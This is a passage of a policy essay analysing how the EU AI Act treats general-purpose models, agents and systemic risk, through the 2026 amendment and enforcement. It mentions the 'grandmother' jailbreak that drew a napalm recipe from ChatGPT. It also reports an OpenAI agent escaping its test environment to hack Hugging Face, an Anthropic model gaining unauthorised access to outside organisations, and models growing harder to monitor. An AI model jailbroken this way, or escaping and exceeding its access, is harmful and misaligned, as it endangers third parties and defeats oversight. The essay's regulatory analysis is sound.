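- **Harm falls on individuals.** General-purpose systems could also polarise a society, weaken people's critical thinking or concentrate power in a few companies.
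- **Harm comes from the dataset.** But researchers took a drug-discovery model, reversed its treatment of toxicity and got 40,000 possible chemical weapons, with nothing wrong in the data.

The last example is a specialised model, not a general-purpose one. It had a clear purpose and the researchers used it for the opposite one, so intended purpose can be a poor guide to the dangers of specialised systems too.

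Boine and Rolnick add that the high-risk duties assume that a system's purpose is known before it is built. A provider cannot choose data that represent the people affected if it does not know who they will be. The customer knows, but becomes involved only after the model has been trained. Boine and Rolnick expected customers to ignore the law, avoid high-risk uses, or attempt the necessary checks and fine-tuning. Many of these customers would be schools, courts and local authorities, which seldom have the means to do those checks and fine-tuning.

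Boine and Rolnick later published a journal article on the subject, *Why The AI Act Fails to Understand Generative AI* (2025). Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in *Lineage Entries*, cite the article's example of a teacher who decides to evaluate students with a language model. Under the adopted Act, someone who changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then have to set up risk management and write technical documentation.

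The historical explanation is plausible but hard to prove. The Commission's February 2020 white paper used biased reoffending scores and biased facial recognition as its concrete examples, and the Commission kept to the paper's approach after OpenAI released GPT-3 that June. But the Act also rests on the EU's power to harmonise rules for its internal market, as Boine and Rolnick acknowledge. That power favoured a product law, whatever kind of AI lawmakers had in mind.

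### The Parliament's rules for foundation models

On 14 June 2023 the Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Under that position, foundation models would not be high-risk by default. They had their own provision, Article 28b, as the law firm Sidley explained in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). This came close to the separate category that Helberger and Diakopoulos had suggested.

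Besides reducing foreseeable risks, the provider of a foundation model would have to:

- use only datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, with outside experts involved in the evaluation
- reduce energy use and waste
- give downstream companies the documentation and instructions they need for their own duties
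- run a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database, with its data sources, computing power, test results and remaining risks

Providers of generative models would also have to meet transparency duties, design their models so that the output did not break EU law, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Boine and Rolnick considered this a significant improvement, but doubted that anyone could fully comply with it. GPT-4 had learned to play chess rather badly, although OpenAI had not trained it to. Other researchers had got a language model to reproduce COMPAS's predictions. Nobody can test every prompt in every context, and in 2023 nobody could explain in detail how a large model turned an input into an output. Boine and Rolnick still opposed lowering the standard, because they thought companies should adapt to the law and release systems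 only once they had proved them safe.

Taken literally, this requirement would have kept GPT-4 off the European market until the science improved, a consequence they do not discuss. A regulator would more likely have read "appropriate" as whatever the best companies could currently manage, and the requirement would then have changed little.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, would not settle the matter. Each test measures how a model does a certain task in a certain context, and Boine and Rolnick expected results to go out of date almost at once because developers keep updating their models.

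Boine and Rolnick also distrusted self-reporting. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning of catastrophic risks from AI while Meta rejected the idea, so companies with similar models might file very different assessments. If a frank assessment delays a release, the company that reports fewer risks gets to market first. Boine and Rolnick feared that this would lead companies to release ever riskier models.

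The Parliament's rules also covered open-source foundation models, which anyone can download and modify. Boine and Rolnick describe both sides of the debate over openness but do not propose a rule of their own. Openness has traditionally worked against concentrated power, though large companies also profit from volunteers' work, and some researchers want to restrict models they consider dangerous. One difficulty for any rule is that a developer cannot repair copies already on other people's computers.

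Their recommendations aim to make faults visible. One concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. For example, a user obtained a recipe for napalm by asking ChatGPT to speak like a late grandmother who used to recite it at bedtime. According to Boine and Rolnick, OpenAI responded to such cases with a "hand patch" that blocked the particular prompt but left the underlying weakness. They wanted providers to disclose these patches publicly. Outsiders could then judge whether a company had solved a problem or hidden it, but a detailed list would also help attackers. Providers could avoid this by disclosing the patches confidentially to regulators.

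They also wanted victims to be able to report incidents, which would answer part of Edwards's complaint that the Act gave affected people no say. The reports would cover criminal uses and harms to society and go into a public database, as in aviation. The AI Office, the new EU supervisory body, would take reports from whistleblowers at AI companies. Incident reports work for single events, such as a model making a false accusation or giving out a napalm recipe, but much less well for polarisation, which has no date or single cause. The regular assessments that Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed would work better for that.

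### Who should answer for the training data

In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, and several partners published a policy brief that directly challenged regulating only the uses of AI. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. In the brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023) argued that some harms are already in the model before anyone adapts it. Models had produced hate speech against minorities and had memorised phone numbers and medical documents. A downstream company usually cannot examine the training data, so in their view only the original developer can deal with such faults.

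Hacker, Engel and Mauer had objected that the Council's definition of general-purpose AI covered even simple image recognition. Gebru and colleagues welcomed that breadth, because a simple statistical model that allocates welfare benefits can also do serious harm. Both groups disliked the Council's opt-out. Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought that no provider of a versatile model could use it in good faith, while Gebru and colleagues expected large companies to use it routinely, with a disclaimer as ineffective as the average privacy notice. The opt-out's wording favours Hacker, Engel and Mauer's view, but a company could have relied on its disclaimer until a regulator showed that the company had reason to expect misuse.

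They disagree mainly about how much a developer can assess in advance. Gebru and colleagues wanted thorough scrutiny before release, but conceded that there was no stable evaluation standard and that nobody could easily ensure that a model works for every use. This concession supports Hacker, Engel and Mauer's view that a developer cannot assess the risks of a particular hiring process. But a developer doesn't need to know its customers to test whether its model reveals phone numbers, and the case for rules on the model is much stronger for risks like this.

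The two sides partly agree on biased data, because Hacker, Engel and Mauer also wanted developers to correct discrimination at the source. Boine and Rolnick show that this would not be enough, because bias also depends on whom the system judges and how people interpret its output. An employer would still have to test a CV ranker on its own applicants.

Helberger and Diakopoulos and the AI Now brief have the better answer on unlawful data. If a developer copies novels without permission or trains on private medical records, the wrong is complete before anyone uses the model, and no start-up can undo it by fine-tuning. Duties tied to high-risk uses come too late, and the exception that Hacker, Engel and Mauer make for discrimination does not cover unlawful data. Copyright and data protection law already apply, as those three could reply, but people can hardly enforce their rights without knowing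 that a developer took their work or data. The Parliament's proposed summary of training material would have helped authors find out, though it covered only copyrighted works and did not entitle anyone to payment.

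## The adopted Act tested against the scholars' objections

The Act adopted in 2024 still classifies AI systems by intended purpose, but it adds a separate chapter for the models they are built on. It replaces the Parliament's term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The chapter's obligations apply to a model's provider whether or not anyone uses the model for a high-risk purpose.

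### Two levels of duties for models

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, list four duties that Article 53 gives every provider of such a model:

- publish a summary of the training content
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems
- give documentation to the authorities on request

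Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have the two documentation duties.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, with no exemption for open-source models. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights, that can spread along the value chain. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

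The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Providers must notify the Commission when a model qualifies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of business users.

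Much of this resembles the 2023 proposals. The separate duties that apply regardless of use are close to Helberger and Diakopoulos's "general-risk" category, and the search for systemic risks is close to the monitoring they wanted for very large models. Most developers have a few minimum duties and need not assess every possible use, as Hacker, Engel and Mauer had urged. The documentation for downstream companies partly addresses Edwards's complaint about access, though she had asked for a right to see the training or testing data.

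Unlike the Parliament's 2023 text, the adopted Act requires risk assessment only for models with systemic risk. Gstrein and colleagues call the final requirements "somewhat relaxed" and point to a clash between the Parliament and more industry-friendly governments. The developer of a mid-sized model can supply hundreds of recruitment firms without any duty under this chapter to look for bias. Each firm then has to find the same fault itself, the waste Hacker complained about when the negotiators reached their deal.

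The Act leaves a similar gap after a model's release. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, note that providers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them once they are on the market. These providers and their customers also don't have to tell each other about serious incidents. If one recruitment firm discovers that a model marks down older applicants, other firms using the model may never hear of it.

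### The compute threshold and the Commission's discretion

Computing power has practical advantages as a measure of risk. A developer can calculate it before release, outsiders can check it, and models that take more computing power to train have tended to be more capable. But Meyers and colleagues consider it a weak proxy because developers increasingly improve models by other means. In distillation, for example, developers use a large model to train a small one that performs almost as well with a fraction of the computing power. The small model may inherit the large one's dangers while staying far below 10^25 operations.

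The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models only partly cover this case. They treat a distilled model as part of the original if the same provider distilled it, but not if another company did. So two companies could have different duties for nearly identical small models, depending on whether they also made the original.

Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users instead, since a fault in a widely used model exposes more people. But a provider knows the number of users only after release, if at all. Computing power seems better as a first filter, provided the Commission uses its authority to designate smaller models. Meyers and colleagues expect the threshold to matter less as the Commission's AI Office gains experience.

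Gstrein and colleagues see leaving so much to the Commission as a problem of democratic legitimacy. They find the general criteria for systemic risk vague and the number 10^25 overly precise. They suspect that lawmakers stopped working through the technical details and instead gave officials the means to investigate the largest models. In their view, unelected officials would then make the real decisions. They recall the EU's phase-out of incandescent light bulbs, which set off a backlash once people realised that "the Commission" had decided it.

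The Parliament and the Council can revoke the Commission's power to amend parts of the Act. That safeguard doesn't cover guidelines, in which the Commission explains how it interprets the Act. Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But companies and regulators will usually follow the guidelines until the Court rules.

### A protein model outside both tracks

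ESM3, a family of AI models for designing proteins, shows the effect of such guidelines. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, lets anyone download the smallest version and offers the two larger ones through an online service with safety filters.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing and building the pathogen. They based these subjective estimates on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. Other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much real-world risk.

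The Act's recitals mention lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and its criteria for designating models mention biological sequences. But a model must be general-purpose before it can have systemic risk, and the Act does not say whether performing many tasks within one science is enough. One recital supports counting ESM3 as general-purpose, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission's guidelines support excluding ESM3, because it generates proteins. Their indicative test is whether a model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

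Qureshi and colleagues think the smallest version passes the computing half of this test, with about 10^24 operations. That figure probably belongs to the largest version. The smallest has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, which by the usual estimate takes about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. If so, the smallest version, the one anyone can download, fails both halves of the test, and removing the language criterion would not be enough to cover it.

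They would prefer the Commission to designate ESM3 under its existing powers and then revise the guidelines. They also consider amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would take longer but fits the problem better, because the danger comes from a specialised skill, as it did with the drug-discovery model that Boine and Rolnick described. The high-risk rules are not an alternative, because Annex III does not list protein design. None of these remedies would recall copies that people have already downloaded.

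### Agents

AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with other software, have purposes too broad for the high-risk list. An office agent might both book travel and rank job applicants, but only the ranking is a listed use. Meyers and colleagues argue that the legal duties for such an agent would change from task to task, or that the strictest ones would apply to everything it does. Some high-risk requirements also suit agents badly. The accuracy requirement, for example, presupposes a correct answer, and there is none when an agent negotiates a price.

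The chapter on models does not fit agents either, because an agent is a finished system. The Act has a category for general-purpose AI systems but attaches few duties to it. The law still partly covers agents, because when an agent runs on a powerful model, the model's provider must assess that model's systemic risks.

Meyers and colleagues add that much of the risk comes from the deployer, who sets the agent's goals and permissions, while the Act puts most duties on the provider. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI models and agents, supported the project behind the paper, but the views are the authors' own. Events in the summer of 2026 count against relying too much on deployers. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained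 unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both happened in the developers' own tests, with no customer involved.

The paper's main proposal holds up better. Every company in the value chain would have to share the information the others need to deal with an incident, and the industry would pool incident reports as aviation does. That would help with faults that nobody can foresee when a product goes on sale.

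### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

The 2023 dispute about classifying versatile systems returned when the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Bollard, King and colleagues point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that the draft had been due by 2 February.

Paragraph 12 concerns systems that a provider presents as broadly applicable. The Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of such a system's intended purpose, and the system as high-risk, unless the provider consistently limits its use or excludes those uses. This applies in particular where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". A ban in the terms of service does not prevent this classification if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use.

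Suppose an employer subscribes to a general chatbot, uploads 200 CVs and asks for the ten best candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so someone should have the provider's duties. Under Article 25, an employer that makes the chatbot high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on those duties. But this rule applies only if the chatbot was not high-risk already, and under paragraph 12 that depends on how the chatbot company describes its product:

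| The company's description of the chatbot | Status when sold | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any task, with no exclusions | High-risk | The chatbot company |
| Terms forbid recruitment, but advertisements show the chatbot choosing candidates | High-risk | The chatbot company |
| All documents clearly exclude recruitment and other high-risk uses | Not high-risk | The employer, if its use changes the intended purpose |

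Where the company has the provider's duties, the employer has only the lighter duties of a deployer. In the last case, the employer has a provider's duties for a system whose training it knows nothing about, which is the problem Edwards described in 2022. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help whoever takes over its role, but not if the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use. By ruling out that use, the chatbot company therefore protects itself and also ends its duty to help, although the employer has at least been warned.

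It is also unclear whether typing a request changes a system's intended purpose. If it does not, nobody has the provider's duties in the last case. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights group CDT Europe asked the Commission to specify when a deployer becomes a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

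If a start-up builds the chatbot on another company's model, the start-up takes the chatbot company's place in the table, and the model's developer has only the duties for models. For a high-risk product, the start-up and its suppliers must agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give. Meyers and colleagues expect small companies to have trouble getting every supplier to sign.

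### The industry objection and a reply

Paragraph 12 would affect many existing products. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, and thinks the Commission may have made the high-risk class hard to avoid. When the consultation closed in July, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups had warned the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk.

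One critic, the software trade association BSA (2026), objects that the draft makes a general-purpose system high-risk if its provider fails to prevent any potential high-risk use downstream. It wants the Commission to keep intended purpose as the test and to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, a member of the Act's official advisory forum who writes as abeldantas and represents a Portuguese technology cooperative calls the industry's reading of paragraph 12 a straw man. According to abeldantas, the paragraph does not make every capable model high-risk, because a provider can avoid that classification by genuinely excluding the high-risk uses. Abeldantas thinks providers can do this because they already train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

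The reply is right that the Act calls for clear and consistent limits in a provider's documents and does not require the provider to make high-risk use impossible. The comparison with bombs is weaker, because ranking strangers' CVs looks much like comparing two drafts of one's own CV, and a chatbot trained to refuse the first would often refuse the second. A chatbot can also fail to refuse, as the napalm recipe showed.

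BSA has a good point about foreseeability. The draft places foreseeable misuse outside a system's intended purpose, but two paragraphs later it uses foreseeability to decide what that purpose is. A court might not accept that. But deleting the later sentence would change less than BSA hopes, because the Act defines intended purpose partly by the provider's sales material. A company that advertises a chatbot for every kind of office work has arguably included recruitment in its intended purpose.

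Two arguments about the Council's 2022 text therefore apply again to paragraph 12. A company that sells its chatbot for all purposes would have to manage the risks of every use in Annex III, which Hacker and his co-authors thought nearly impossible. To avoid this, it must exclude those uses, much as under the Council's good-faith opt-out. Providers will probably sell a general edition with exclusions and a separate, compliant product for recruitment. Job applicants would benefit only if employers then stopped using the general edition to rank them, and the guidelines cannot ensure that.

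The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

### The amendment of July 2026

Nobody has to comply with the high-risk rules in this example yet. The Council gave final approval to an amendment on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

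One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. These standards matter a great deal to a product-safety law like the Act, because companies that follow them can presume that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead refers providers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption.

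The amendment also gives the AI Office oversight of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI's chatbot counts as high-risk, the AI Office will generally supervise it, while a national authority will supervise a start-up's CV ranker built on the same model. Gstrein and colleagues had worried that national enforcement would be uneven, as it was in data protection, where critics accused the Irish authority of being too cautious with large American companies. The amendment reduces that risk for the biggest providers, but not for most of the companies that build on their models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

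### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

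The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than thirty recipients. Some questions concerned safety and others copyright, particularly for companies that had not published a summary of their training content. Helberger and Diakopoulos had wanted rules on training data that apply regardless of how the model is used, and the copyright questions show that the AI Office is starting to enforce such rules.

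The AI Office also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblower reports and reports from downstream companies. Boine and Rolnick had called for the first two. The third lets a start-up report a model's developer for withholding documentation.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about the summer's hacking incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so an accident while testing an unreleased model may fall outside the rules.

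Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are relevant, but the Commission is relying on the companies to describe their own failures. Boine and Rolnick warned in 2023 that a provider has reasons to report fewer risks than it sees.

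An open letter to EU leaders in November made the same criticism of the whole systemic-risk tier. Its signatories, who include policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to go beyond requesting information by using evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on how to evaluate models with systemic risk.
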